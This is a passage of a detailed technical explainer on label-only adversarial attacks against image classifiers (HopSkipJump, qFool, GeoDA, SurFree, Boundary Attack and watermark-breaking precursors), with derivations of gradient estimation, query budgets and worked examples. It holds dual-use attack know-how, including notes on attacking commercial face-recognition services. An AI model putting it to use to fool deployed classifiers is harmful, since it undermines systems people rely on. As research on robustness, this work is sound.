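# Hard-label attacks that estimate or exploit the decision boundary's direction: HopSkipJump, qFool, GeoDA, SurFree and their successors

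## What can an attacker learn from labels alone?

An adversarial example is an input altered, usually too slightly for a person to notice, so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it. For example, a network that correctly labels a photograph "tiger cat" may label it "bus" after a tiny change to the pixels. In a hard-label attack, also called a decision-based attack, the attacker constructs such an input while seeing only the class the model predicts, not the model's internals or confidence scores.

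Other attacks use more than the model's labels. White-box attacks follow the model's gradient, score-based attacks approximate that gradient from the predicted probabilities, and transfer attacks build an example on a substitute model, hoping it also fools the real one. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, argued that the label-only setting deserved separate study because deployed systems rarely expose scores and because a defence that hides or scrambles gradients still has to output a label.

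Each input the attacker submits to the model is a query, and the number allowed for one image is the query budget. When *HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) introduced the best-known attack of this family, Google's image-recognition service accepted 1,800 requests a minute. At that rate, a thousand queries take about half a minute and a million take more than nine hours. A service may also block a user who sends a long run of nearly identical images.

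### The classifier as a yes-or-no function

An image classifier takes d numbers and returns a label. The numbers are pixel values from 0 to 1, and a 224 × 224 colour image has d = 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 of them. Internally, the classifier computes a probability for every class, then returns the most probable class.

An attacker starts with an image x that the model classifies correctly. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives the altered image any other label, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the model gives it a class the attacker chose in advance. The images that meet the attacker's goal form the adversarial side of the image space. Chen and colleagues define a function φ, with φ(z) = +1 if the image z is on the adversarial side and −1 if it is not. The attacker can see φ(z), which is the sign of a margin S(z), but not S(z) itself. For an untargeted attack, S(z) is the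 highest probability among the wrong classes minus the probability of the right one. For a targeted attack, it is the probability of the chosen class minus the highest probability among the rest. The decision boundary is the set where S is zero. The attacker looks for the z closest to x that has φ(z) = +1.

Since φ has two values, a query yields at most one bit. A thousand queries therefore yield at most a thousand bits, far too few to map a surface in a space of 150,528 dimensions. An attack with a budget of this size can work only if the boundary is regular. These attacks exploit its smoothness, which makes it look nearly flat up close. *SurFree* (Maho, Furon and Le Merrer, 2020) justifies this approximation by citing earlier experiments that found the boundaries of deep networks to be smooth, with low curvature.

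### Distances and pixel levels

Which adversarial image is closest to the original depends on how distance is measured. The L2 distance is the Euclidean length of the perturbation, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The L-infinity distance is the largest change to any single value. Authors usually report the median distance over the test images after a given number of queries.

To turn an L2 distance into pixel levels, divide by √d and multiply by 255. For d = 150,528 the root is about 388. Chen and colleagues report a median L2 distance of 9.75 after 1,000 queries for their untargeted attack on ResNet-50, a 50-layer network trained on the ImageNet photograph collection. Dividing gives 0.025, or about 6.4/255 per value. This is a root-mean-square average, so some values change by more. An L-infinity distance needs only the factor of 255: their median of 0.057 at the same budget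 means that no value moves by more than about 14.5 levels. (Chen and colleagues call these levels "bits", which they are not in the usual sense.)

Brendel and colleagues instead report the squared L2 distance divided by d. Their median of 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ on ResNet-50 corresponds to an L2 distance of about 0.12 if pixel values run from 0 to 1. Their description of the method uses pixel values from 0 to 255, but the figure would be implausibly small on that scale.

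### Reaching the boundary

The attacker first needs an image on the adversarial side of the boundary. For an untargeted attack, Chen and colleagues blend the original with uniform random noise and raise the share of noise until the label changes. Brendel and colleagues draw every pixel at random and reject draws that do not change the label. For a targeted attack, both start from an image that the model already assigns to the target class. One passage in the HopSkipJump paper swaps these two starting points, but its account of the experiments describes them correctly. After 1,000 queries on ResNet-50, the median distance from the original image was 71.99 for the targeted attack and 9.75 for the untargeted one. Part of the gap comes from the harder goal, but Chen and colleagues also suspect that starting from an arbitrary image of the target class can trap the attack in a poor local minimum.

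The attacker then uses binary search to move the starting point to the boundary. The straight segment from x to the starting point crosses the boundary because it begins on the original's side and ends on the adversarial side. The attacker queries the midpoint. If it is adversarial, it becomes the new far end of the segment; if not, it becomes the new near end. Each query halves the segment, so a length of 100 shrinks to about 0.1 after ten queries and about 0.0001 after twenty. The attacker keeps the adversarial end, which is now right next to the boundary, and "boundary point" means such a point from here on. If the segment crosses the boundary several times, the search finds one of the crossings, not necessarily the nearest.

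Chen and colleagues stop when the remaining fraction of the segment falls below d^(−3/2) for L2 attacks, which takes 26 queries at d = 150,528. For L-infinity attacks their threshold is d^(−2), which takes 35 queries. In that case the attacker caps the change to every value at a limit c and searches for the smallest c at which the clipped image is still adversarial, rather than searching along a segment.

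### What the closest point looks like

A boundary point found this way is usually a bad adversarial example. A simple test of how bad uses the boundary normal, n, which is the unit vector perpendicular to the boundary at that point, pointing into the adversarial side. It is also called the gradient direction, because S rises fastest along it.

Let z be a boundary point and v = z − x its perturbation. We can write v as the sum of a part along the boundary normal n and a part t tangent to the boundary. If t is not zero, moving z by −εt for a small ε > 0 keeps it on the boundary to first order and reduces its squared distance from x by about 2ε‖t‖², so z is not the closest boundary point. At the closest boundary point, t must therefore be zero, and v is parallel to n, with a cosine of 1 between them.

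Chen and colleagues state this as the condition for a stationary point. The condition is necessary but not sufficient, because a curved boundary may satisfy it at several places, some much farther away than others. The argument also leaves out the limits of 0 and 1 on pixel values, which can stop a move before it is complete.

An L-infinity limit instead lets every value change by up to the same amount c. On a flat boundary, the best perturbation is then c times the signs of n, which changes each value by the full c in the direction of the matching entry of n. This is why L-infinity versions of these attacks work with signs.

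Suppose that d = 150,528, that the boundary is a hyperplane at L2 distance 0.16 from x, which is about what strong attacks reach on undefended ImageNet networks, and that the first binary search ends at a boundary point 40 away from x. This flat-boundary assumption is generous over a distance of 40, but it makes the geometry exact. Along any direction u from x, the boundary lies at a distance of 0.16 divided by the cosine between u and the normal n.

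| Cosine between the perturbation and the normal | L2 distance to the boundary | Average change per value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.004 | 40 | 26/255 |
| 0.016 | 10 | 6.6/255 |
| 0.1 | 1.6 | 1.1/255 |
| 0.5 | 0.32 | 0.2/255 |
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.1/255 |

So the first boundary point lies in a direction almost 89.8 degrees away from the right one, which is typical. In 150,528 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 1/388, or 0.0026, with any fixed direction. At that angle the boundary is about 62 away, and half of all random directions point away from it altogether. This explains why, as Brendel and colleagues remarked, a line search in a random direction produces perturbations orders of magnitude larger than those of other attacks.

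An attacker needs only a rough estimate of the normal, as long as it is much better than chance. In the table, a direction whose cosine with the normal is only 0.1 is 84 degrees off, yet it cuts the perturbation from 40 to 1.6.

### One loop, three ways to choose a direction

HopSkipJump and related attacks share a loop. The attack finds the boundary by binary search, chooses a direction, moves, and returns to the boundary by another search, ideally at a point closer to x, then repeats from there. Each return takes only a few dozen queries. The attacks differ mainly in how they choose the direction.

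The attacker can estimate the boundary's normal by submitting many small random variations of a boundary point and averaging them according to the side on which each one falls. HopSkipJump, qFool and GeoDA all do this. *Back in Black* (Mahmood, Rathbun and colleagues, 2021), a survey of black-box attacks, dates qFool to March 2019 and GeoDA to March 2020. Maho and colleagues point out that the adversarial image does not improve while the attacker uses queries on the estimate. Plotted against queries, the image's distance from the original falls in steps with long plateaus between them.

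An attacker can also assume the boundary is flat. If it is a hyperplane, elementary geometry determines its closest point to the image, and the attacker can aim for that point directly. qFool and GeoDA do this after estimating the boundary's normal. SurFree, from November 2020, applies the same geometry inside a two-dimensional slice through the image and never estimates the normal.

The attacker can instead try directions and keep those that help. SurFree also does this, picking its slices at random. A later example, *ADBA* (2024), compares two directions without locating the boundary along either. The attacker submits one image in each direction at the same distance from x, and if only one is adversarial, its direction is better. In the running example, a direction with cosine 0.006 meets the boundary at about 27 and one with cosine 0.004 meets it at 40, so two queries at distance 30 are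 enough to rank them. Two full binary searches would take about fifty. The distance has to fall between the two crossings, because otherwise both images receive the same answer and the attacker can't tell which direction is better.

### Boundary Attack and the watermark breakers

In the deep-learning literature, attacks that try directions came first. Boundary Attack, which Brendel and colleagues introduced in 2017, is a random walk along the boundary. From an adversarial point, it takes a random sideways step, adjusted to keep the distance to x the same, and queries the result. If the new point is still adversarial, the attack takes a small step straight towards x and queries again. It keeps only moves that stay on the adversarial side. Next to a flat boundary, about half of all sideways steps should remain adversarial, so the attack shortens its steps when the share falls well below half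 and lengthens them otherwise. The final results were good. In the units above, its median distance on ResNet-50 was 0.12, compared with 0.11 for DeepFool and 0.18 for the Carlini–Wagner attack, both of which use the model's gradients. However, Maho and colleagues estimate that it needed around a million queries per image. Chen and colleagues attribute part of this inefficiency to discarding rejected steps, which also carry information about where the boundary lies.

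Brendel and colleagues cite earlier label-only attacks, from 2004 onwards, on linear classifiers and on classifiers with a convex region for one class, but none of these carries over to deep networks. A closer precedent comes from digital watermarking, the practice of hiding a mark in an image to prove its origin. A watermark detector outputs "present" or "absent", and an attacker who can query it wants to remove the mark while changing the image as little as possible. Researchers in watermarking and adversarial machine learning had taken little notice of each other's work. Quiring, Arp and Rieck (2018), in *Forgotten Siblings*, wrote out the optimisation problems for removing a watermark and for evading a classifier, and found them equivalent.

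Maho and colleagues, one of whom had worked on breaking watermarks, trace the ingredients of current attacks (binary search to the boundary, gradient estimation there, and restriction of the search to fewer dimensions) to a watermarking literature that begins in 1997. *New sensitivity analysis attack* (2005) contains a convergence proof for one of the early algorithms and a non-iterative replacement, aimed at one class of watermarks. In *The blind Newton sensitivity attack*, Comesaña, Pérez-Freire and Pérez-González (2006) removed the need to know anything about the detection function beyond its binary output.

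Comesaña and Pérez-González (2007), in *Breaking the BOWS Watermarking System*, describe an attack that uses only the detector's decisions. The attacker starts from a random perturbation and scales it by bisection until the image sits on the detector's boundary. The attacker then changes one component of the perturbation slightly, bisects again, and records how the squared length of the scaled perturbation changes. Doing this for every component gives a gradient. The attacker searches for a step size that shortens the perturbation, then repeats the process. Comesaña and Pérez-González tested the attack on three 512 × 512 images from a public watermark-breaking contest. They had first worked out the secret key, which let them run the detector on their own machines without a limit on calls. One full pass left a distortion of 0.3 to 0.4 grey levels per pixel. Computing only 4,096 of the 262,144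 gradient components brought the distortion below about 2.6 levels. They also noted that an attacker who knew which 12 of the 64 frequency patterns in each 8 × 8 block carried the mark could work more than five times faster.

Maho and colleagues call HopSkipJump "very similar" to the watermark attack. The loops are nearly the same, but that description understates how differently the two attacks estimate the gradient. The watermark attack uses a whole bisection for each component. At d = 150,528 and twenty queries per bisection, one complete gradient would take about three million queries. HopSkipJump's first estimate uses 100 queries in total, each of which probes all 150,528 values at once.

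## How is the boundary's normal estimated from yes-or-no answers?

HopSkipJump, qFool and GeoDA estimate the boundary's normal in the same basic way. The attacker adds a short random vector, or probe, to a boundary point and submits the resulting image. If the image lands on the adversarial side, the attacker keeps the probe unchanged; otherwise, the attacker reverses it. The average of the resulting vectors over many probes points roughly along the normal. This is a Monte Carlo estimate, which uses an average of random samples in place of an exact calculation.

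Let z be the boundary point, u₁ to u_B a set of B random unit vectors, and δ the probing radius. Chen and colleagues compute

g = (1/B) × [φ(z + δu₁)u₁ + φ(z + δu₂)u₂ + … + φ(z + δu_B)u_B]

where φ is +1 for an image on the adversarial side and −1 otherwise. The attacker then scales g to unit length. The probes don't depend on each other's answers, so the attacker can submit them all in one batch.

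### Why the sideways parts cancel

A probe u can be written as u = an + s, where a is its component along the normal n and s is its sideways part. If the boundary is flat and passes exactly through z, the label depends only on the sign of a. When a is positive, the attacker keeps the probe as it is, and it contributes an + s. When a is negative, the attacker reverses the probe, and it contributes |a|n − s. In both cases, the contribution has a positive component along the normal.

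For every probe with sideways part s, an equally likely probe has the same a and the sideways part −s, and it receives the same label. The sideways parts therefore average out to zero over many probes, leaving n times the average of |a|. In d dimensions that average is about √(2/(πd)), or 0.0021 for d = 150,528.

*A geometry-inspired decision-based attack* (Liu, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2019) uses the same cancellation argument for qFool. Its probes all have the same length, and it scales their signed sum to unit length, which gives the same estimator as HopSkipJump's. *GeoDA* (Rahmati, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, 2020) draws the probes from a normal distribution centred on the boundary point. A flat boundary cuts this distribution in half, and the mean of the adversarial half lies on the normal, about 0.8 standard deviations from the boundary. Reversing the probes in the other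 half lets the attacker use both halves to locate that mean. In high dimensions the two kinds of probe are nearly interchangeable, because almost all normally distributed vectors have about the same length.

Drawing the probes from a normal distribution makes it easy to favour some directions over others. If the probes have covariance matrix Σ, their signed average points along Σn instead of n. Rahmati and colleagues use this to restrict the probes to a low-frequency subspace, and also to bias the estimate towards a direction g that the attacker has reason to trust. For the latter they set Σ = βI + (1 − β)ggᵀ, where I is the identity matrix and β is between 0 and 1. The signed average then points along βn + (1 − β)(g·n)g. In their experiment, g came from a white-box attack on a substitute network. They also suggest using the estimate from the attack's previous round as g, since the attacker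 has already made the queries for it.

### How accurate is the estimate after B queries?

Cancellation is only complete with infinitely many probes. With B probes, the component of g along the normal is still about √(2/(πd)). The sideways part is a sum of B vectors of length almost 1 in unrelated directions, divided by B, so its length is about 1/√B. With 1,000 probes at d = 150,528, g has a component of 0.0021 along the normal and a sideways part of length 0.032. The estimate is therefore mostly error. From these two lengths, the cosine between g and the true normal is

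cosine ≈ 1/√(1 + πd/(2B))

This calculation assumes a flat boundary that passes exactly through z. *PopSkipJump* (Simon-Gabriel, Sheikh and Krause, 2021) gives a more general formula that covers classifiers with random answers. It reduces to this one (with d − 1 in place of d) when the answers are deterministic and z is on the boundary. The paper also inverts the formula to show that the attacker needs about (πd/2) × C²/(1 − C²) queries to reach a cosine C. At d = 150,528, that is about 79,000 queries for a cosine of 0.5 and a million for 0.9.

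Li, Xu and colleagues (*QEBA*, 2020) prove a related result for probes that are exactly perpendicular to one another. The signed sum of B such probes has length √B whatever the labels, so the cosine is easy to compute. Its expected value is at most c√(B/d), where c lies between 2/π and 1, and approaches this bound as the probing radius shrinks to zero. For large d, c is close to √(2/π), or 0.80. Li and colleagues put the cosine at about 0.02 for 100 queries on a 224 × 224 colour image.

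The table compares both formulas for d = 150,528. The last column gives the distance at which an attacker searching from the original image along the estimated normal would reach the boundary, using the earlier example of a flat boundary 0.16 away from the image.

| Queries B | Cosine, independent probes | Cosine, perpendicular probes | L2 distance to the boundary along the estimate (independent probes) |
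|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.021 | 0.021 | 7.8 |
| 1,000 | 0.065 | 0.065 | 2.5 |
| 10,000 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.79 |
| 100,000 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.29 |
| 150,528 | 0.62 | 0.80 | 0.26 |

Making the probes perpendicular makes no practical difference at realistic budgets, because random vectors in so many dimensions are already almost perpendicular. As long as the cosine is small, it grows with the square root of B, so doubling the cosine takes four times as many queries. Even so, 1,000 queries give a cosine 25 times the 0.0026 typical of a random direction, and the distance column shows the effect on distance.

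The formula also gives the number of queries that prior knowledge can replace. A direction from a substitute network whose cosine with the true normal is 0.1 is as good as an estimate from about 2,400 queries, which explains the appeal of Rahmati and colleagues' tilted probes.

Rahmati and colleagues' own accuracy result, their Lemma 2, bounds the error of the average before it is scaled to unit length. For N normally distributed probes with variance 1, the average differs from its expected value by at most

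√(Tr(R)/N) + √(2λ log(1/q)/N)

with probability at least 1 − q. R is the covariance matrix of one signed probe, λ is its largest eigenvalue, and Tr(R), the sum of its variances, is almost exactly d. With 1,000 queries and q = 0.05, the first term is 12.3 and the second is less than 0.1. The expected value, which points along the normal, has a length of only 0.8. The permitted error is thus about fifteen times as large as the signal, in line with the cosine of 0.065. Taken alone, the lemma doesn't guarantee that the estimate points into the correct half of the space until N exceeds πd/2, or about 236,000 queries. Its advantage over a standard large-sample argument is that it holds for any finite N.

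### The bias from a curved boundary

Real boundaries aren't flat, so some probes receive a label that doesn't match their side of the tangent plane. Chen and colleagues' Theorem 2 bounds the resulting bias. It assumes that z lies exactly on the boundary and that near z the gradient of the margin S changes by at most L per unit of distance. The cosine between the *expected* estimate and the true gradient ∇S is then at least

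1 − 9L²δ²d²/(8‖∇S‖²)

As δ goes to zero this goes to 1, so the estimate is asymptotically unbiased in direction.

The proof divides the sphere of probe directions into three parts. A short step changes S by δ∇S·u plus a correction of at most Lδ²/2. In a cap of directions around the normal, the first term outweighs the correction, so the label must be +1, and in the opposite cap it must be −1. In the thin band between them, around the equator, the correction could decide the label either way. The sideways components cancel in the two caps, by the same symmetry as before, so only the band can tilt the average away from the normal. Chen and colleagues bound the probability p that a probe falls in the band and assume the worst about the labels there. They compare the resulting error, at most 3p, with the average normal component, which is of order 1/√d. Since p is proportional to δ√d, the ratio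 is proportional to δd, and squaring it gives the δ²d² in the theorem.

This theorem describes the average over infinitely many probes. An estimate from 100 queries can have an unbiased direction in this sense and still be 88.8 degrees off, because almost all of its error comes from the randomness of the probes. The theorem gives a reason to expect that more queries will help, and the finite-sample formula gives the number needed.

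The bound could also be much tighter. The proof allows the average of the probes in the band to be a unit vector pointing sideways. But those probes point in all directions, so even the least favourable labels could give their average a sideways length of only about √(2/(πd)), or 0.002. Using this figure in the proof replaces d² with d, apart from a constant.

Li and colleagues' result for perpendicular probes scales better with the dimension d. Their lower bound on the expected cosine is the flat-boundary value multiplied by 2(1 − w²)^((d−1)/2) − 1, where w = Lδ/(2‖∇S‖). Theorem 2 guarantees a positive cosine only for δ below about 0.94R/d, where R = ‖∇S‖/L is roughly the distance over which the gradient can turn substantially. Li and colleagues' bound guarantees one for δ up to about 2.4R/√d, which is nearly a thousand times larger at d = 150,528. If R were 10, the two limits would be 0.00006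 and 0.06.

### How long should the probes be?

Binary search stops with z slightly inside the adversarial side, at some distance h from the boundary. A probe changes the label only if its component along the normal, toward the boundary, is larger than h. For a probe of length δ in d dimensions, that component is typically δ/√d, or 1/388 of the probe's length at d = 150,528. If h is several times δ/√d, nearly every probe receives the label +1, and the signed average is just an average of random vectors. Chen and colleagues bound the share of probes that cross the boundary by (2/c)exp(−c²/2), where c is about h√d/δ. At c = 3, this bound is below 1%.

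Probes that are too long can give misleading labels because the boundary curves. If its radius of curvature is R, the boundary bends away from its tangent plane by about δ²/(2R) at a distance δ. Once this exceeds δ/√d, the typical distance a probe moves along the normal, the curvature determines many of the labels. So δ has to be large compared with h√d and small compared with 2R/√d, and the attacker doesn't know R.

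Chen and colleagues set δ without using any answers from the model. For L2 attacks, they use δ = √d·θ·D, where D is the distance from the original image before the latest binary search and θ is the fraction of the segment at which the search stops. Because θ = d^(−3/2), this gives δ = D/d. For L∞ attacks, δ is also D/d, with D measured in the L∞ norm. They base θ on Theorem 2, which calls for a radius proportional to 1/d. With δ = D/d, the theorem's bound becomes 1 − (9/8)(D/R)², which does not depend on d. The rule differs from ordinary numerical differentiation, where the best step is about as small as rounding error allows.

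Under this rule, the depth h is at most θD, which equals δ/√d, the typical distance a probe moves along the normal. If h reaches that limit and the boundary is flat, about 84% of the probes are adversarial. The split is usually much more even early in an attack, because the segment from the original then meets the boundary at a very shallow angle, so a small leftover length along the segment gives a far smaller depth.

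Liu and colleagues use the probes' labels to adjust the radius. If the boundary is locally flat, about half of the probes should be adversarial. After each batch, they multiply the radius by 1 + φρ, where ρ is the difference between 0.5 and the adversarial share, and φ here is a sign that sets the direction of the change. This needs no extra queries because it reuses labels the attacker already has.

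The probe variance should be neither too small nor too large. Rahmati and colleagues submitted 1,000 probes around one randomly found boundary point of an image classifier, for a range of variances. At very small variances, no probe received the correct label, because the boundary point sat slightly inside the adversarial side. At large variances, no probe did either, because the noise alone was enough to cause misclassification. This second result is a sign of curvature, since a flat boundary would have kept the shares of correct and incorrect labels near one half at any large radius. Between these extremes, the shares were roughly equal, and Rahmati and colleagues choose the variance there.

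An excess of adversarial labels can therefore mean that the probes are too short or too long. As printed, the sign in Liu and colleagues' rule doesn't seem able to distinguish the two cases. If ρ is 0.5 minus the adversarial share, the rule starts by lengthening the probes, and a run of all-adversarial batches lengthens them by half each time, even if they are already too long. An even split of labels doesn't prove that the boundary is flat either, because the wrong labels in the two directions can balance next to a saddle-shaped boundary.

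### Subtracting the average answer

When the labels are uneven, the plain average wastes most of its information. Suppose that 98 of 100 probes are adversarial. The two exceptions tell the attacker the most about where the boundary lies, but they have no more weight than the other 98, whose sideways parts fill the average with noise. Chen and colleagues correct for this by subtracting the mean answer, which they call a baseline:

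ĝ = (1/(B − 1)) × Σ (φ(z + δu_b) − φ̄) u_b

where φ̄ is the mean of the B answers. In the example, φ̄ = 0.96. The 98 common answers now have a weight of 0.04 each, and the two exceptions have a weight of −1.96. The correction needs no extra queries, and it doesn't change the expected estimate, since random directions average to zero.

The table gives the effect for a flat boundary and a batch much smaller than d, calculated with the same two lengths as before. The depth of z is in units of δ/√d. The last two columns compare the cosine with the one the same number of probes would give if z were exactly on the boundary.

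| Depth of z | Adversarial probes | Relative cosine, plain average | Relative cosine, with baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 84% | 61% | 83% |
| 2 | 98% | 14% | 45% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 1% | 15% |

The third column follows from the factor exp(−h²d/(2δ²)), which multiplies the component of the estimate along the normal. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues' formula contains the same factor, but the printed version multiplies the depth by the spread of the probes when it should divide the depth by the spread.

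According to Chen and colleagues' Theorem 3, the baseline reduces the variance of the estimate by a fraction ψ whenever the expected answer, E[φ], is larger in absolute value than some multiple of 1/√B. At B = 100, this requires a split of about 60 to 40 between the two answers. The condition is correct, but the printed size of the reduction is wrong. For large B, the printed ψ is about 4E[φ]², which would make the variance negative once the expected answer passed 0.5. One step of the proof uses the probability of an adversarial answer, which lies between 0 and 1, but the theorem replaces it with the mean of the ±1 answers. With that corrected, the reduction is about E[φ]². At a depth of 1 in the table, the expected answer is 0.68 and the baseline removes nearly half of the variance.

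### Measured cosines and the choice of radius

Chen and colleagues tested their probing radius and baseline on a 20-layer residual network for CIFAR-10, a dataset of 32 × 32 colour images (d = 3,072). They ran the L2 attack on randomly chosen images and compared the estimate with the network's true gradient every tenth round up to round 60. They repeated the comparison with probing radii of 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 times their proposed value. The proposed radius gave the highest cosine similarity on average. The baseline raised the similarity further, especially at the badly chosen radii where the labels were most uneven.

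The paper reports the cosines as box plots, without numbers. Its batch size is 100√t in round t, so the flat-boundary formula gives a cosine of 0.25 in round 10 (316 probes) and 0.37 in round 60 (775 probes). These values are much higher than on ImageNet because d is 49 times smaller.

The appendix defines the proposed radius in this experiment as 10√d·θ·D. With θ = d^(−3/2), that is 10D/d, ten times the radius in the main text. If θ had the same value in both places, the main-text radius corresponds to the experiment's 0.1 setting, which did worse on average than the larger radius. Anyone who reimplements the attack has to choose between the two radii.

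Numerical precision also favours the larger radius. Neural networks usually compute in single precision, where neighbouring numbers between 0.5 and 1 are 6 × 10⁻⁸ apart. For a 224 × 224 colour image at an L2 distance of 1, the rule D/d changes a typical pixel value by only 1.7 × 10⁻⁸. In bright pixels, rounding removes most of these changes, so the model receives nearly the same image each time. At ten times the radius, most of the changes survive. The main-text rule is even worse for the L∞ attack, where the typical change is about 10⁻⁹ at the median distance of 0.057 that the attack reaches after 1,000 queries.

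Simon-Gabriel and colleagues increased the probe radius by much more than a factor of ten. They wanted longer probes because short ones give noisier answers when the classifier is random, so they first checked how longer probes affect the attack on ordinary, deterministic networks. They raised the radius from D/d to D and coarsened the binary search in proportion. HopSkipJump's results barely changed over several orders of magnitude. For their own attack they chose a radius of √d·D/100, which is about 200 times the original rule on MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits, and about 1,700 times on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10 this makes the probes more than half the distance to the original image.

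This is good evidence that the radius in Theorem 2 is far smaller than necessary, which is consistent with the earlier comparison with Li and colleagues' bound. A larger radius also shortens the binary search, which takes 7 queries if it may stop at 1% of the segment, compared with 18 for the original threshold on CIFAR-10. But both data sets have small images, and the rule doesn't carry over to large ones. At d = 150,528, √d/100 is 3.9, so the probes would be almost four times as long as the distance to the original, well outside the range that Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tested.

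Real services usually take images with whole-number pixel levels from 0 to 255, which adds another constraint. At a distance of 40, HopSkipJump's main-text radius changes a typical value by less than 0.0002 of a level, so rounding erases the change completely. Li and colleagues, who attacked two commercial face-recognition services, round each probe image themselves before submitting it, then average the changes that remain instead of the original random vectors. The averaged vectors then match the images the model classifies, but rounding can still erase a probe's change entirely. To change a typical value by half a level, a random probe needs a length of about 0.76, nearly 3,000 times the 0.00027 that the main-text rule gives at a distance of 40.

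## How does HopSkipJump turn the estimate into a smaller perturbation?

A batch of 100 probes gives the attacker a unit vector 88.8 degrees from the boundary normal. HopSkipJump, which Chen and colleagues first released as Boundary Attack++, steps along this vector, deeper into the adversarial side, then returns to the boundary.

### One round of the L2 attack

Round t begins with an adversarial image y, which is the starting image in round 1 and the result of the previous step in later rounds.

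1. Binary search on the segment between the original x and y, down to a fraction d^(−3/2) of its length. The adversarial end is the new boundary point z, at distance D from x.
2. Submit 100√t probes around z, compute the estimate with the baseline, and scale it to a unit vector g.
3. Set the step length to ξ = D/√t and query z + ξg. If the image is not adversarial, halve ξ and query again. Repeat until it is.
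4. Use z + ξg as the y of the next round.

After the last round, one more binary search brings the image back to the boundary. By default, the attack also clips every pixel value to the range from 0 to 1.

In the binary search, the attacker looks for the smallest α for which the image (1 − α)x + αy is still adversarial. The published update formula puts the weight α on the original image instead, which contradicts the paper's search procedure. MindSpore's *Source code for mindarmour.attacks.black.hop_skip_jump_attack*, a port of the attack for Huawei's machine-learning framework, uses the formula given here. The port also differs from the paper in the first round, setting the probing radius to 0.1 instead of D/d.

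The halving loop in step 3, which Chen and colleagues call geometric progression, always ends because z is slightly inside the adversarial region. If g points the wrong way, the loop may halve the step twenty or more times and stop at an image almost identical to z, so the round doesn't reduce the perturbation.

### Where the queries go

For a 224 × 224 colour image, each binary search takes 26 queries and each step search at least one. The first T rounds, including the final return to the boundary, therefore take about

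26 + 27T + 100 × (√1 + √2 + … + √T)

queries. This comes to about 1,000 for five rounds, 4,900 for sixteen and 19,600 for forty-two. An attacker with a budget of 1,000 queries can thus move the image only about five times. Finding the starting image costs extra. MindSpore's port takes about eleven queries for it, one for a random image and ten to blend that image with the original.

Binary search's share of the queries falls as the batches grow, from about 16% of the first 1,000 to 6% of the first 20,000. The searches still take up much of the waiting time because each of their queries depends on the answer to the previous one.

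Some of these queries also achieve little. When y is at a distance of 1 from the original, sixteen halvings shrink the remaining segment to about 4 × 10⁻⁸ per pixel value, which is too small for single-precision numbers to resolve in bright pixels. Most of the last ten queries then use nearly the same image.

The number of rounds matters when comparing implementations. MindSpore's port documents a default of 64 rounds, or about 36,000 queries, but its code sets the default to 20, or about 6,700.

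### A worked round

In the running example, the boundary is a hyperplane 0.16 away from the original x, and the first boundary point z is 40 away from x. The perturbation z − x therefore has a cosine of 0.004 with the hyperplane's normal, while the first estimate has a cosine of 0.021 with it. The first step has the full length of 40 because HopSkipJump divides the distance by the square root of the iteration number, which is 1.

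The step moves the image 40 × 0.021 = 0.84 along the normal, so its distance from x in that direction grows from 0.16 to 1.0, and it is now much deeper inside the adversarial side. But the rest of the step is in a random direction almost perpendicular to z − x, so the total distance from x grows from 40 to about √(40² + 40²) = 57.

The binary search then shrinks the whole perturbation until its part along the normal falls from 1.0 back to 0.16. The total distance shrinks in the same proportion, to 16% of 57, or about 9. This round has reduced the perturbation from 40 to about 9, even though the estimate was almost entirely noise.

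### How poor estimates add up

The same calculation works for any round. Let r be the cosine between the current perturbation and the normal, c the cosine of the new estimate, and η the step length as a fraction of the current distance. As long as the cosines are small, the perturbation after the round has a cosine of

r′ = (r + ηc)/√(1 + η²)

with the normal, and its length is 0.16/r′. The parts along the normal add directly, because both point the same way. The sideways parts are unrelated to each other, so they add like the sides of a right triangle. The perturbation's direction therefore improves with each round, although no single estimate gets much better.

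The table applies this to the running example, with a small correction for larger cosines in the later rounds.

| Round | Probes | Cosine of the new estimate | Cosine of the perturbation after the round | L2 distance after the round | Queries so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.021 | 0.017 | 9.2 | 150 |
| 2 | 141 | 0.024 | 0.028 | 5.7 | 320 |
| 3 | 173 | 0.027 | 0.038 | 4.2 | 520 |
| 4 | 200 | 0.029 | 0.047 | 3.4 | 750 |
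| 5 | 224 | 0.031 | 0.055 | 2.9 | 1,000 |
| 16 | 400 | 0.041 | 0.13 | 1.2 | 4,900 |
| 42 | 648 | 0.052 | 0.26 | 0.61 | 19,600 |

In round 42, the new estimate is still 87 degrees off, but the perturbation has five times its cosine.

The best choice of η is c/r, which gives r′² = r² + c², so the squared cosines at most add in each round. According to the formula from Simon-Gabriel and colleagues, c² is proportional to the number of probes while the cosine is small. With ideal steps on a flat boundary, the perturbation would therefore be as well aligned as a single estimate made from the probes of all rounds. The 838 probes of the first five rounds would give a cosine of 0.060. HopSkipJump's own step lengths give 0.055, which is close to this limit.

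Unlike HopSkipJump, GeoDA (Rahmati and colleagues) searches from the original image along the latest estimate alone in each round, and earlier estimates only influence where it takes the next batch of probes. On the flat boundary, GeoDA reaches a distance of 7.8 after one round, compared with 9.2 for HopSkipJump. With the same batches, it would do worse after five rounds, at 5.2 compared with 2.9.

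The table understates the distances for real networks. Chen and colleagues' median distance after 1,000 queries on ResNet-50 is 9.75, more than three times the calculated 2.9. The boundary may be further than 0.16 from many of their images. The calculation also assumes that the normal is the same everywhere and that no step has to be halved. On a curved boundary, an estimate made at a distance of 40 from the original image may be a poor guide to the normal near that image.

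### When a step is too long

A step can be too long in two ways, and the halving loop detects only one of them.

The loop detects steps that leave the adversarial side. If the boundary is flat, a step that points into the adversarial side stays there at any length. Suppose the adversarial side is a ball of radius R. A step that starts on its surface, in a direction that has cosine c with the inward normal, leaves the ball after a distance of 2Rc. With c = 0.021, a step of 40 stays inside only if R is at least about 950. If R is 100, the step can be at most 4.2 long, so the attack has to halve it four times, to 2.5. Because the estimates are so poor, even a gently curved boundary can force the attack to take short steps.

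The other problem is a step that stays adversarial but makes the perturbation longer. The perturbation grows if r′ is smaller than r. Squaring both sides of (r + ηc)/√(1 + η²) < r and cancelling gives

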